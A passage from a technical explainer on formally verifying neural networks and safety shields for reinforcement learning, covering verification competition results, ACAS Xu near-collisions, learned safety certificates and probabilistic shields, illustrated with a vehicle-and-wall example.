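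Nine years later, the competition posed 186 queries about the same networks and properties, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools settled every query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network, so their times are easy to compare. The table matches them to the last six queries in the 2026 results, which are in the same order and have the same verdicts wherever Reluplex reached one.

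| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | proved in 5.4 hours | proved in 5.9 seconds |
| 6 | proved in 50 hours | proved in 8.4 seconds |
| 7 | ran out of time | counterexample in 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | counterexample in 11 hours | counterexample in 1.3 seconds |
| 9 | proved in 28 hours | proved in 4.8 seconds |
| 10 | proved in 5.5 hours | proved in 4.6 seconds |

Some of the gain comes from hardware, since Vibecheck ran on a graphics processor. But nnenum proved the sixth property in 36 seconds using only ordinary processors (64 virtual cores), so better algorithms probably explain much of the difference.

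The results also show how much branching contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bound propagation without branching, settled 92 of the 186 queries. The other 94 needed more than this, and the three best tools all use branch and bound.

Vibecheck came second overall. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and describe it as "vibe-coded". The competition recorded no wrong answers from it, but such a check can miss a false proof, as a later section explains. Writing a competitive verifier used to take a specialist group years, so coding agents could make it much easier to build one for a particular kind of mask.

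Each of these proofs concerns a single piece of advice. Proving that an aircraft avoids a collision when it follows the advice for a minute requires analyzing the closed loop, which the next section covers.

### Where the tools still fail

Image networks are much harder to verify. The main-track benchmark with the lowest success rate has 60 queries about six image classifiers. For each query, a tool must determine whether the classification stays correct if every pixel changes by a small amount, such as 2/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 (63%), with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

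The 63% somewhat understates what the tools can do, because the benchmark's designer favored hard queries. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about these classifiers, allowing 1,000 seconds each, and about 5% timed out. He then selected the 60, taking 18 of them from the queries that timed out. But he had trained the classifiers with a method meant to make such proofs easier, so the tools would probably do worse on an ordinary image network.

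The difficulty depends on more than the network's size. The competition's largest image network has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. Some of those properties let only a single pixel change, so most of the network hardly varies within the region.

These results suggest that present tools can readily verify a learned mask with a few hundred units and a handful of physical quantities as input, even over large regions. For a mask that takes a camera image as input, proofs are often possible for tiny changes to a given picture, but it is unrealistic to expect a proof for every picture the camera might take.

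### From one region to all states

Most queries about image networks concern a small region around one sample. The property checked is usually *local robustness*, meaning that the network gives the same answer throughout the region as at its centre. A locally robust network can still give wrong answers, because the answer at the centre may be wrong, or may be correct there but wrong elsewhere in the region.

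For example, the vehicle's mask correctly permits a speed of 4 at distance 14. A verifier can prove that the mask gives the same answer at every distance within 5 units, from 9 to 19. The proof is sound, even though the region includes the false allow at distance 9. To find the error, the query has to compare the mask with the specification instead of with the mask's own answer at distance 14.

Even with the right property, a proof for one region does not cover the states outside it. Developers often report the share of test samples for which a local proof succeeded. One of the six classifiers above classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the tool proved for 66.0% of the test images that no permitted change would make the classification wrong. These percentages are measured on a sample, so they have the same limits as a violation rate, especially for an agent that seeks out unusual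 states.

Local proofs establish a result for the whole declared state set only if their regions cover it completely. With five inputs scaled from 0 to 1, covering everything with regions that extend 0.05 in each direction from their centres would take 100,000 queries, which is feasible if each takes a second. Branch and bound covers the same set with fewer regions because it uses large ones where the bounds are tight enough and small ones only near the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions.

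## Proving that a neural controller or safety certificate works over time

An aircraft that follows ACAS Xu gets new advice every second, and each turn it makes changes the networks' next inputs. Whether it avoids a collision therefore depends on the *closed loop*, the controller and its environment together.

Researchers prove closed-loop safety in two main ways. *Reachability analysis* computes, step by step, all the states the system can reach. The alternative is a *certificate*, a function of the state that proves safety for episodes of any length if it satisfies certain conditions on single steps.

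### Following a set of states

Let f be the environment model, so that f(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s. From the starting states X₀, the possible states after each further step under a policy π are

X_{t+1} = { f(s, π(s)) : s in X_t }

If none of the sets X₀ to X_T contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for T steps. With a neural policy and continuous variables, these sets usually have complicated shapes, so tools enclose each one in a simpler shape, such as a box. The box also contains states that the system can't reach, and the tool has to follow those in the next step as well.

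Suppose the vehicle starts from a standstill at a distance of 15 to 20, uses the exact mask and always takes the highest permitted speed, braking where the mask forbids everything. It never crashes. The table compares the states it can reach with those given by a calculation that keeps only the range of distances and the range of speeds.

| Step | States the vehicle can reach | Distances in the box | Speeds in the box | States in the box |
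|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 to 14 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 to 10 | 3 to 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 8 |
| 7 | 3 | −2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 8 |

At step 5, only a vehicle at distance 6 can have a speed of 4. The box doesn't keep this link between distance and speed, so it also includes speed 4 at distance 3, where a crash is unavoidable. By step 7 the box contains negative distances, so the tool reports that a crash is possible when it isn't.

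Following each of the six starting distances separately would give the exact result here, but a continuous system with several variables would need far more pieces. Tools can also use slanted shapes that capture how distance and speed vary together. Marzari and colleagues describe the same trade-off for neural controllers. The excess grows with the number of steps, and the splitting needed to contain it limits the size of the system the method can handle.

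A result for T steps also does not extend to step T + 1 unless all the new states lie in sets already analyzed. The exact calculation for the vehicle meets this condition, because after nine steps every vehicle is standing at the wall and stays there. But the result covers only this one policy. Verifying the mask for every policy would require following every permitted action from every state, which makes the sets larger.

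### Near-collisions in ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks keep two aircraft apart. They assumed favorable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft with the system on board follows all advice instantly. A near-collision means that the aircraft have lost vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't active yet.

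The analysis runs backwards from the near-collisions:

1. Divide all near-collision states into 1,267,200 cells by position, speeds, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft are closing vertically.
2. For each cell, compute exactly which states lead into it from one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on these earlier states and keep those where the advice is the one that leads into the cell.
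4. Repeat with the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter ends in that cell. If some of them are more than 60,760 feet apart, the analysis has found an encounter that ends in a near-collision.

The third step would normally require a verifier, because each set contains infinitely many states. Bak and Tran avoid this by rounding the state to a grid before it enters the network. This leaves finitely many inputs, so they can run the network on each one. They then replay every near-collision in the original system, without rounding, to check whether it still occurs.

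Finding a real counterexample usually took less than a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back, causing a near-collision that would not have happened without the system. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the end, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives very different numbers, and Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause.

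Random simulations rarely find such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters with both aircraft at the same height, and found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million encounters. In all these failures, the aircraft carrying the system flew at no more than 452 feet per second. The backward analysis found failures at up to 964 feet per second, so someone relying on the simulations could easily have concluded that faster aircraft were safe.

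The analysis proved that no near-collision occurs at speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof holds for the system with rounding, so an operator relying on it would have to install the rounding step too. It also checks the separation only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer between checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets would extend the method to continuous time.

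The backward method also takes little compute. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler related system, with both speeds fixed, took 227 processor-hours. At the same fixed speeds, the backward analysis of the larger ACAS Xu networks took about two processor-hours (61 seconds on 128 virtual processors).

### Certificates and the masks they define

A certificate avoids following the system over many steps. Let h(s) be a function that is positive exactly when s is unsafe. For the vehicle, h is −d. The certificate V marks a state as safe if V(s) ≤ 0, and it is valid for a policy π if two conditions hold for every state s in the declared state set:

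V(s) ≤ 0 ⇒ h(s) ≤ 0 (*constraint satisfaction*)

V(s) ≤ 0 ⇒ V(f(s, π(s))) ≤ 0 (*forward invariance*)

The states with V(s) ≤ 0 then form an invariant set under π, and by the induction proof given earlier, every episode that starts in this set stays safe. (The declared set must be one that the system can't leave, since the conditions don't cover any states outside it.)

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* provides a natural choice for V, the worst value of h that the policy will ever encounter:

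V(s) = max_t h(s_t) = max{ h(s), V(f(s, π(s))) }

If the vehicle always brakes, the worst value comes at the end of braking, and V(d, v) = v(v − 1)/2 − d. The states with V ≤ 0 are exactly the invariant set K from the earlier section.

A *barrier function* doesn't have to equal this worst value. It only has to satisfy an inequality, for example

V(f(s, π(s))) ≤ (1 − α) · V(s) wherever V(s) ≤ 0

with α between 0 and 1. This implies forward invariance and also means that the system can use up at most a share α of its remaining safety margin in one step. A *Lyapunov function* is a related certificate whose value has to keep falling until the system settles at a target state.

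A mask follows directly from V. It permits an action if the next state still has a value of at most 0:

m(s, a) = 1 if V(f(s, a)) ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

For the vehicle this means d − v' ≥ v'(v' − 1)/2, or equivalently d ≥ v'(v' + 1)/2, which is the exact mask. Closure holds by construction. The choice condition follows from forward invariance, because the action that π would take is always permitted. The agent can follow any other policy, since π is only needed as a backup. But a poor backup makes the mask too strict. If π brakes late, fewer states count as safe under V, and the mask forbids actions that a better backup could recover from.

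This mask has to predict the next state before every decision. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) instead proposes a framework for verifying functions that take both the state and the action, as a learned mask does. The developer still needs an environment model to prove anything about what happens after an action, but the filter doesn't need one when it runs.

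### Training until the proof succeeds

A network that has learned V from examples will be slightly wrong in places. The vehicle's learned mask is exactly what the formula above gives for the network

V̂(d, v) = ReLU(v − 1) + ReLU(v − 2) − d

which lacks the term ReLU(v − 3). At distance 5 with speed 4, V̂ is 0, so it marks the state as safe. Braking leads to distance 2 with speed 3, where V̂ is 1, and this breaks forward invariance. It is the only counterexample among the 105 states, and all three of the mask's false allows lead into it.

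A developer would then train the network further on this counterexample. A common training signal reduces the difference between the next state's value and the current one's. Raising V̂ at distance 5 with speed 4 is the correct way to reduce it. Lowering V̂ at distance 2 with speed 3 also reduces it, but a vehicle in that state can't stop in time either, so that state becomes the next counterexample. Training can also create false blocks by raising V̂ too much at distance 6, where speed 4 is still safe. The developer therefore has to repeat the search and the training until a verifier finds no counterexample.

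Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, built this loop into a tool called Cersyve. It proves both conditions over the entire bounded state space, in three stages:

1. *Pre-training*: the network learns to satisfy the recursive equation for V on randomly drawn states. The equation includes a discount factor that helps training converge but tends to make the set of states marked as safe too large.
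2. *Adversarial training*: a gradient-based search looks for many counterexamples at once, and the network trains on them.
3. *Verification-guided training*: once the search stops finding counterexamples, a mixed-integer solver checks both conditions. If it finds a counterexample, the process returns to the second stage. If there is none, the certificate is valid.

To check forward invariance, the solver analyzes a single network that combines the policy π, the environment model f and two copies of the value network V. This network outputs V(s) and V(f(s, π(s))), and the solver looks for a state s where V(s) ≤ 0 and V(f(s, π(s))) ≥ 0. A state where V(f(s, π(s))) is exactly 0 meets the second condition but doesn't violate invariance, so the solver can occasionally reject a valid certificate.

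Yang and colleagues tested Cersyve on nine control tasks. Each value network has two hidden layers of 32 units, and all computation ran on an ordinary eight-core processor. The last column estimates, from random samples, how many of the states that are safe under the policy are also marked safe by the finished certificate.

| Task | State variables | Fine-tuning (seconds) | Final proof (seconds) | Safe states recognized |
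|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 28.5 | 0.5 | 94.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31.4 | 3.9 | 96.2% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175.0 | 11.6 | 91.1% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 184.7 | 1.4 | 75.0% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 55.3 | 2.9 | 90.6% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 83.3 | 171.5 | 40.4% |
| Point mass | 4 | 321.7 | 48.2 | 59.4% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 333.7 | 311.9 | 87.2% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 853.8 | 5.5 | 40.3% |

The proof for the robot arm, which has six variables but linear dynamics, took much less time than the one for the cart and pole, which has four variables and nonlinear dynamics. But the solver rejected the arm's certificate 14 times before the final proof, and it rejected certificates for other tasks another seven times. Each time, counterexamples remained even though a dedicated search had found none.

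Unverified certificates can be wrong in practice. Other researchers had trained a value network for the robot dog task and used it as a safety filter on a real robot. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that this network marks as safe but from which the simulated robot later violates the safety constraint. The verified network marks the same state as unsafe.

### What makes the loop work

Yang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of their method to measure each part's contribution. During pre-training, Cersyve penalizes the network when neighbouring states activate different ReLU units, which reduces the number of linear pieces the solver has to check. With neither this penalty nor a substitute for it, the quadrotor proof exceeded the two-hour limit, and the unicycle proof took 43 minutes instead of 12 seconds. But weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's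 weights small, gave much of the same benefit. With it, the unicycle proof also took 12 seconds, and the cart-and-pole proof was faster than with the new penalty (133 seconds). The new penalty clearly helped on the quadrotor, where the proof took 2.9 seconds, compared with 141 seconds with weight decay.

The search for counterexamples matters most on the larger tasks. Most counterexamples lie along the boundary of the set marked as safe, but ordinary gradient search gets stuck when it reaches that boundary. Cersyve turns the search direction so that the search can continue along the boundary. On the robot arm, this was the only one of three search methods that finished within 100,000 training iterations.

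Training on counterexamples also tends to shrink the set of states marked as safe. Without a countermeasure, the robot arm's certificate ended up marking no states as safe, and the cart-and-pole certificate marked only 1.4% of the safe states as safe. An empty set still satisfies both conditions. To limit the shrinkage, Cersyve looks for states outside the set that satisfy the safety constraint and enter the set in one step, and lowers their values. An older method that lowers the values of random states did equally well on the robot arm but needed three times as many iterations. Even with these measures, the certificates for the robot arm and the cart and pole miss about 60% of the safe states, so masks based on them would block many safe actions.

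The yearly verification competition uses these tasks as a benchmark. Ladner and colleagues explain that each task has two certificates, one taken directly from pre-training and one after fine-tuning, and that each is already combined with the policy and the environment model. In 2026, three tools settled all 12 of the benchmark's queries, with 6 proofs and 6 counterexamples. The even split presumably reflects the two versions of each certificate. Yang and colleagues had chosen a basic solver because the advanced tools, most of them designed for image classifiers, did worse on such small networks. A developer with a certificate of this size can now use a general-purpose verifier.

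### Certificates with a known error

Cersyve doesn't need V to be accurate as long as both conditions hold. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, instead prove a limit on the error of a learned value function and then allow for it. They work in continuous time, where the true value function V* satisfies a differential equation instead of a recursive one. The network V_θ can go wrong in two ways. It can miss the known values at the final time T, by at most ε₁, and it can violate the differential equation, by at most ε₂. If these limits hold everywhere in the region of interest, then

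|V_θ(t, x) − V*(t, x)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ · (T − t)

The signs are the reverse of Cersyve's, so V* is at most 0 where no controller can guarantee to avoid the unsafe states until time T. A state is certainly safe if V_θ is above the error limit and certainly unsafe if V_θ is below minus that limit. If V_θ is in between, the state could be either. With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.02, the limit is 0.03 for a horizon of one second but 0.21 for ten seconds, so here too precision falls as the horizon gets longer.

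To prove the two limits, Solanki and colleagues use dReal, a solver that works with functions such as sines and exponentials. It searches for a point where the error is too large, and the network then trains on new samples near that point. dReal can handle smooth networks and nonlinear dynamics, but no algorithm can settle every problem of this kind. Their worked example is the double integrator, essentially a continuous version of the vehicle, in which a controller sets the acceleration of an object described by its position and speed. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to value functions learned by reinforcement learning and also demonstrates it on a double integrator.

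### Deriving the network's property from a proof about motion

*Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for proving statements about systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use a proof in this logic to derive the property a neural controller must satisfy. A network verifier then only has to check individual decisions.

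Suppose a continuous version of the vehicle decides every T seconds whether to accelerate at rate A or brake at rate b. It can still stop in time as long as d ≥ v²/(2b). Accelerating for T seconds brings it vT + AT²/2 closer to the wall and raises its speed to v + AT. Acceleration is therefore safe if

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 5 and a decision every half second, this requires 54.35 metres. The general proof must show that any controller that accelerates only under this condition, and otherwise brakes to a stop, never hits the wall. The verifier then searches for a state in which the network permits acceleration although the inequality is false.

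A negative answer guarantees safety indefinitely, including at every moment between decisions. The ten ACAS Xu properties didn't come from such a proof. They are sensible requirements for advice in particular situations, but nobody has shown that advice satisfying them keeps aircraft apart. The near-collisions that Bak and Tran found make it very unlikely that it does.

The difficult part is finding the inequality and proving it sufficient. School physics is enough for a vehicle and a wall, but two manoeuvring aircraft require an expert. The inequality also contains the square of the speed, and many verifiers accept only linear constraints. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's new file format can express nonlinear operations. This should make such queries easier to write, but the tools still have to solve them. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*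 (2025) applies the logic's theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to neural networks that drive a car.

### State variables and learned dynamics

Marzari and colleagues observe that learned certificates shift the verification burden rather than remove it, and the number of state variables still limits what verifiers can handle. According to Yang and colleagues, most earlier methods for proving neural certificates worked only on systems with fewer than four variables or a special structure. Two earlier projects reached six variables, but training took hours and the certificates covered small regions. Cersyve also goes no higher than six variables, but it takes only minutes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train a controller and a Lyapunov function together in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, and still describe the lack of stable and scalable algorithms for training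 and verification as the main difficulty.

One way around the limit is to describe the system with fewer variables. Yang and colleagues did this for a robot dog. The robot has many joints, but its certificate uses only five numbers, which give its velocity and the positions of the goal and the obstacle. These numbers don't fully determine what the robot does next, because that also depends on its legs. They therefore trained a network on recorded movements to predict the next five numbers, and the proof assumes these predictions are exact. This makes the proof feasible, but its conclusion may not hold for the real robot if the predictions are wrong.

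In seven of the nine tasks, the proof relies on a fitted network for the dynamics, the safety constraint or both. The original equations are known for most of these tasks, and Yang and colleagues replaced them only because their solver needs piecewise linear functions. Another benchmark in the competition also uses a small network in place of the physics of a quadrotor. A proof that holds for the fitted system may not hold for the real one if the two differ near the boundary of the safe set.

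A proof can allow for such differences if the developer knows how large they can be. Let f̂ be the fitted model, and suppose that the real next state differs from its prediction by some error e of size at most ε. Forward invariance then becomes

V(s) ≤ 0 ⇒ V(f̂(s, π(s)) + e) ≤ 0 for every e with |e| ≤ ε

The solver can treat e as another unknown and search for the worst case, which results in a stricter mask. If the vehicle could slide up to one unit further than predicted in every step it moves, a new speed of 4 would require a distance of 14 instead of 10.

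The error limit ε must hold in every state the proof covers. Yang and colleagues fitted their models by minimizing the average squared error on sampled transitions, and a small average doesn't rule out a large error in a few states. A developer who estimates ε from test drives is again relying on measurements, and a single state where the error exceeds that estimate can make the proved mask unsafe.

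## Computing a mask from a model of the environment

A proof of closure needs a model of the environment, and a developer who has one can compute a shield directly from it instead of learning a mask. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) treats the computation as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move for the agent.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

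The algorithm keeps a set W of states that still look safe:

1. Put every state that isn't unsafe into W.
2. Delete each state in which every action could lead out of W.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.
4. In the states that remain, permit exactly those actions that can only lead to states in W.

With N(s, a) again standing for the states that can follow action a in state s, each round computes

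W_{k+1} = { s in W_k : N(s, a) ⊆ W_k for some action a }

Each round can only remove states, so the algorithm always stops if there are finitely many states. The final W is the largest invariant set. Könighofer and colleagues run the same calculation backwards from the unsafe states, in time linear in the size of the model.

For the vehicle, the algorithm starts with all 105 states.

| Round | States deleted (d, v) | States left |
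|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3), (0, 4), (1, 4), (2, 4) | 99 |
| 2 | (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 4) | 96 |
| 3 | (5, 4) | 95 |
| 4 | none | 95 |

The state (5, 4) remains after two rounds because braking leads to (2, 3), which isn't a crash. But from (2, 3) the vehicle can at best reach (0, 2), where a crash is unavoidable. Round 1 therefore deletes (0, 2), round 2 deletes (2, 3), and round 3 deletes (5, 4). All three of the learned mask's false allows lead to (5, 4).

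Step 4 then permits 255 of the 285 state-action pairs, the same pairs that the exact mask permits. The algorithm needed only the rules of motion and the definition of a crash, not the formula for the braking distance.

### When the model leaves something out

The main objection to shields is that the guarantee holds only for the model. At distance 6 with speed 4, the exact mask permits only braking, which takes the vehicle to distance 3 with speed 3. If the brakes fail for that one step, the speed stays at 4 and the vehicle ends up at distance 2. Even if the brakes work from then on, the next step moves it 3 units and into the wall. The proof is still correct because it assumes that the brakes always work.

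The developer can add brake failures to the model. But if any braking step might fail, the worst case is that all of them do. The algorithm then takes 21 rounds to delete every state in which the vehicle is moving, and the mask only lets the vehicle stand still. A model that allows at most one failure per episode is more useful. Until that failure has happened, it requires a distance of 10 instead of 6 at speed 4. However, the guarantee doesn't cover a second failure.

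### Shields that tolerate some risk

Probabilities offer a way between these extremes. Let r(s) be the lowest accident probability that any policy can achieve from state s. The risk of an action is then the average of r over the states that can follow it:

risk(s, a) = Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) · r(s')

A threshold shield permits an action if its risk is at most some tolerance. Suppose each braking step fails independently with probability 1%, and a failed step leaves the speed unchanged. At speed 4, the lowest possible risk depends on the distance as follows.

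| Distance at speed 4 | Lowest crash probability |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3.9% |
| 7 | 3.0% |
| 8 | 2.0% |
| 9 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.06% |

At distance 6, all four braking steps have to work, while at distance 10 the vehicle can survive any single failure. With a tolerance of 5%, the shield permits the same actions as the exact mask. With a tolerance of 1%, it lets the vehicle hold speed 4 only at distance 14 or more. The step uses up 4 units, so holding speed at distance 13 would leave the vehicle at distance 9, where the risk is slightly above 1%.

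*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that computes these risks once before training and passes the result to the learning algorithm as an ordinary action mask. If no action is within the tolerance, the tool permits only the least risky ones. This would happen if the vehicle's brakes failed at distance 12 with speed 4, leaving it at distance 8 with a risk of 2%.

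An earlier design, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), allows an action only if its risk is at most a fixed multiple of the risk of the safest available action. If the safest action has zero risk, the limit is also zero, so the shield blocks every action with any risk.

Because small risks per step add up, developers often count only accidents within a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission. Könighofer and colleagues used 20 steps for a simulated delivery drone that had a 5% chance of being blown off course in each step. With zero tolerance for the risk of an accident, the drone took a long detour around a building. With a tolerance of 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings, learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield.

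### Why a limit on each action is not enough

Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold. This holds for the risk of each action, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, but not for the risk over a whole episode, because the agent can repeatedly take risks that the threshold allows.

In an example from Heck and colleagues, the last of three steps carries an unavoidable 10% risk of an accident. In each of the first two, the agent chooses between a harmless action and one with a further 10% risk. With a tolerance of 20%, a threshold shield permits the first risky action because the total risk would be 19% if the agent then chose the harmless action. If no accident occurs, the same calculation permits the second risky action. An agent that takes both has an accident with probability 27.1%.

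Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem, described earlier with two roads, explains why this is hard to repair. A shield sees only the path the agent is on, but the overall accident rate also depends on what the agent would have done on the other paths. They define two simple shields that make opposite assumptions about those paths:

- The *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible elsewhere. They prove that it never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it can let an unacceptable one through. With a tolerance of 50%, it permits the fatal action on both roads.
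- The *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour elsewhere. They prove that it always keeps the accident rate within the tolerance, but it permits the fatal action on neither road. In their experiments it was as strict as a shield with zero tolerance.

*Saturated* shields lie between these. They are safe but would become unsafe if they permitted any additional policy. In the two-road example, such a shield can permit the fatal action on one road and forbid it on the other. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, and they approach one step by step. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of situations and the agent's choices in them. For each entry, they add the choice to the shield and calculate the highest accident rate that any permitted policy could cause. If this rate is above the tolerance, they remove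 the choice. The result depends on the order of the log, since adding an early choice can raise the accident rate so much that a more useful choice can no longer be added.

The shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it could permit the fatal action on whichever road the vehicle was on, and the vehicle would always crash.

The table gives their results for a simulated delivery drone whose agent pursued reward without regard to safety. The tolerated accident rate was 20%.

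| Shield | Accident rate | Share of the agent's choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | 0% | 20.7% |
| Threshold on each action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built between episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The threshold shield had no effect here, since the agent's accident rate without a shield was also 24.0%. In a power management task with a tolerance of 1%, a threshold shield let the failure rate reach 47.9%. The constructed shields always stayed within the tolerance, but they didn't always help the agent. For a drone that acted at random, the shield built from a log permitted 72.2% of choices, no more than the zero-tolerance shield.

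### Probabilities estimated from samples

These guarantees require exact probabilities, which developers rarely know. If they use the failure rate seen in tests, the shield may be too lenient. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a confidence interval for each transition probability and assumes the worst values within those intervals.

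Suppose the vehicle's brakes fail once in 100 tests. The 95% interval for the failure rate reaches 5.4%, so the shield has to use an assumed crash probability of 20% at distance 6 and speed 4. If the brakes fail 100 times in 10,000 tests, the interval reaches only about 1.2%, and the assumed crash probability falls to 4.8%. With a tolerance of 5%, this state would count as acceptable only after the longer test.

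The shield also tracks a risk budget, which is the accident probability the agent is still allowed. Before each step, the agent divides the budget among the possible next states. Each state must get at least its unavoidable risk, and the average over the next states may not exceed the current budget, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. This also avoids the two-road problem, because the agent must divide its 50% before it knows which road it will be on. For example, it could give one road a budget of 100% and the other none. The shield then has a limit on the agent's risk on the other road as well as on the one it is on.

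Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy obeying this shield stays within the tolerance as long as all the intervals contain the true probabilities. If each of n intervals is wrong with probability at most τ, the guarantee holds with confidence at least 1 − nτ. Under further conditions, they also prove that the agent loses little reward under the shield compared with the best safe policy, and loses less as the intervals narrow.

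They tested the method on three small environments, with two versions of each, using an overall confidence of 95% and between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built, while shields based on the measured rates alone often fell short with small and medium samples. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could satisfy the requirement. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated for three random seeds, which is too few to measure a low accident rate, so the main support for the method is the proof.

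At 20,000 samples for each of the vehicle's 315 state-action pairs, the proof would need 6.3 million samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took theirs from a simulator, so their guarantee applies only to that simulator. Samples can't rule out a failure that never appears in them, so the developer has to know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for each. If the brakes wear out, the measured intervals no longer apply.

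### Learned formulas and backup policies

Another reply to the objection is to learn the model while the agent runs. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, present VELM, a system that searches for a formula that predicts the next state using arithmetic, sines and cosines. VELM uses the formula's largest error on the recorded data as a margin around every prediction.

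The agent's neural policy is hard to verify over many steps, so VELM fits a simpler controller to it. This controller is linear in the state, with different coefficients for each time step, and VELM adjusts it until reachability analysis proves it safe in the learned model. VELM then lets the neural policy act only if every next state within the margin lies in the region where the simple controller provably stays. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

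If the real next state falls outside the margin with probability at most δ in each step, the agent is still safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^t. For δ = 0.1% and 200 steps, this bound is 82%. But VELM takes the margin from the largest error observed so far, so it doesn't establish a value for δ. The first policy also runs without a shield, because there is no model yet.

In tests on ten control tasks, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps during training than SPICE, an earlier method based on neural models. Almost all of VELM's violations came from the first policy, which ran without a shield. VELM also overrode fewer actions than SPICE on most tasks, including 12% compared with 81% on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. In a car-following task similar to the vehicle and the wall, the shield sometimes had to override actions long before a collision was close, because braking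 later would not have prevented it.

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train two policies, one to perform the task and a backup to minimize the probability of an accident. The shield permits an action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup is below a limit for that step. Otherwise the backup acts. The limits for all steps may add up to no more than the total tolerance, which deals with the accumulation problem.

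How much this guarantees depends on what the developer knows:

- With known probabilities, the shield works from the first episode.
- With probabilities estimated from experience, it works once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number grows in proportion to (H/ε)² · S · log(A·S/δ), where H is the number of steps to look ahead, ε the permitted error, S and A the numbers of states and actions, and δ the accepted chance of being wrong. For the vehicle, with H = 10, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to roughly 900 million tries per state-action pair, apart from an unspecified constant.
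- Without any model, the guarantee applies only after the risk estimates have converged.

The stated guarantee also needs a small correction, because the per-step limits leave out the risk that the backup itself can't avoid. Suppose the tolerance is 10% over two steps, or 5% per step. The first step has an unavoidable risk of 9%, so the shield hands control to the backup. In the second step, the shield permits an action with a risk of 4%. The total risk is 12.6%, although the backup alone would have stayed within the tolerance. The correction is to subtract the backup's initial risk from the tolerance and divide the remainder among the steps.

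In experiments, RECREG mostly reached the required safety level with far less data than the bound requires. With known probabilities, it also earned more reward in all four environments than an older shield that, like the robust shield, divides a risk budget among the next states. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the older shield's complicated choices, which make learning harder. They also built a version that reduced violations in video games and simulated robots. That version relies on a neural model of the environment, and its guarantee holds only if the model is accurate enough.

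### Too many states to list

Each added variable multiplies the number of states, a problem known as *state explosion*. A model of two vehicles like the one in the example has 105² = 11,025 states, and a model of five has about 12.8 billion. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer's tool lists states individually, which limits it to small models.

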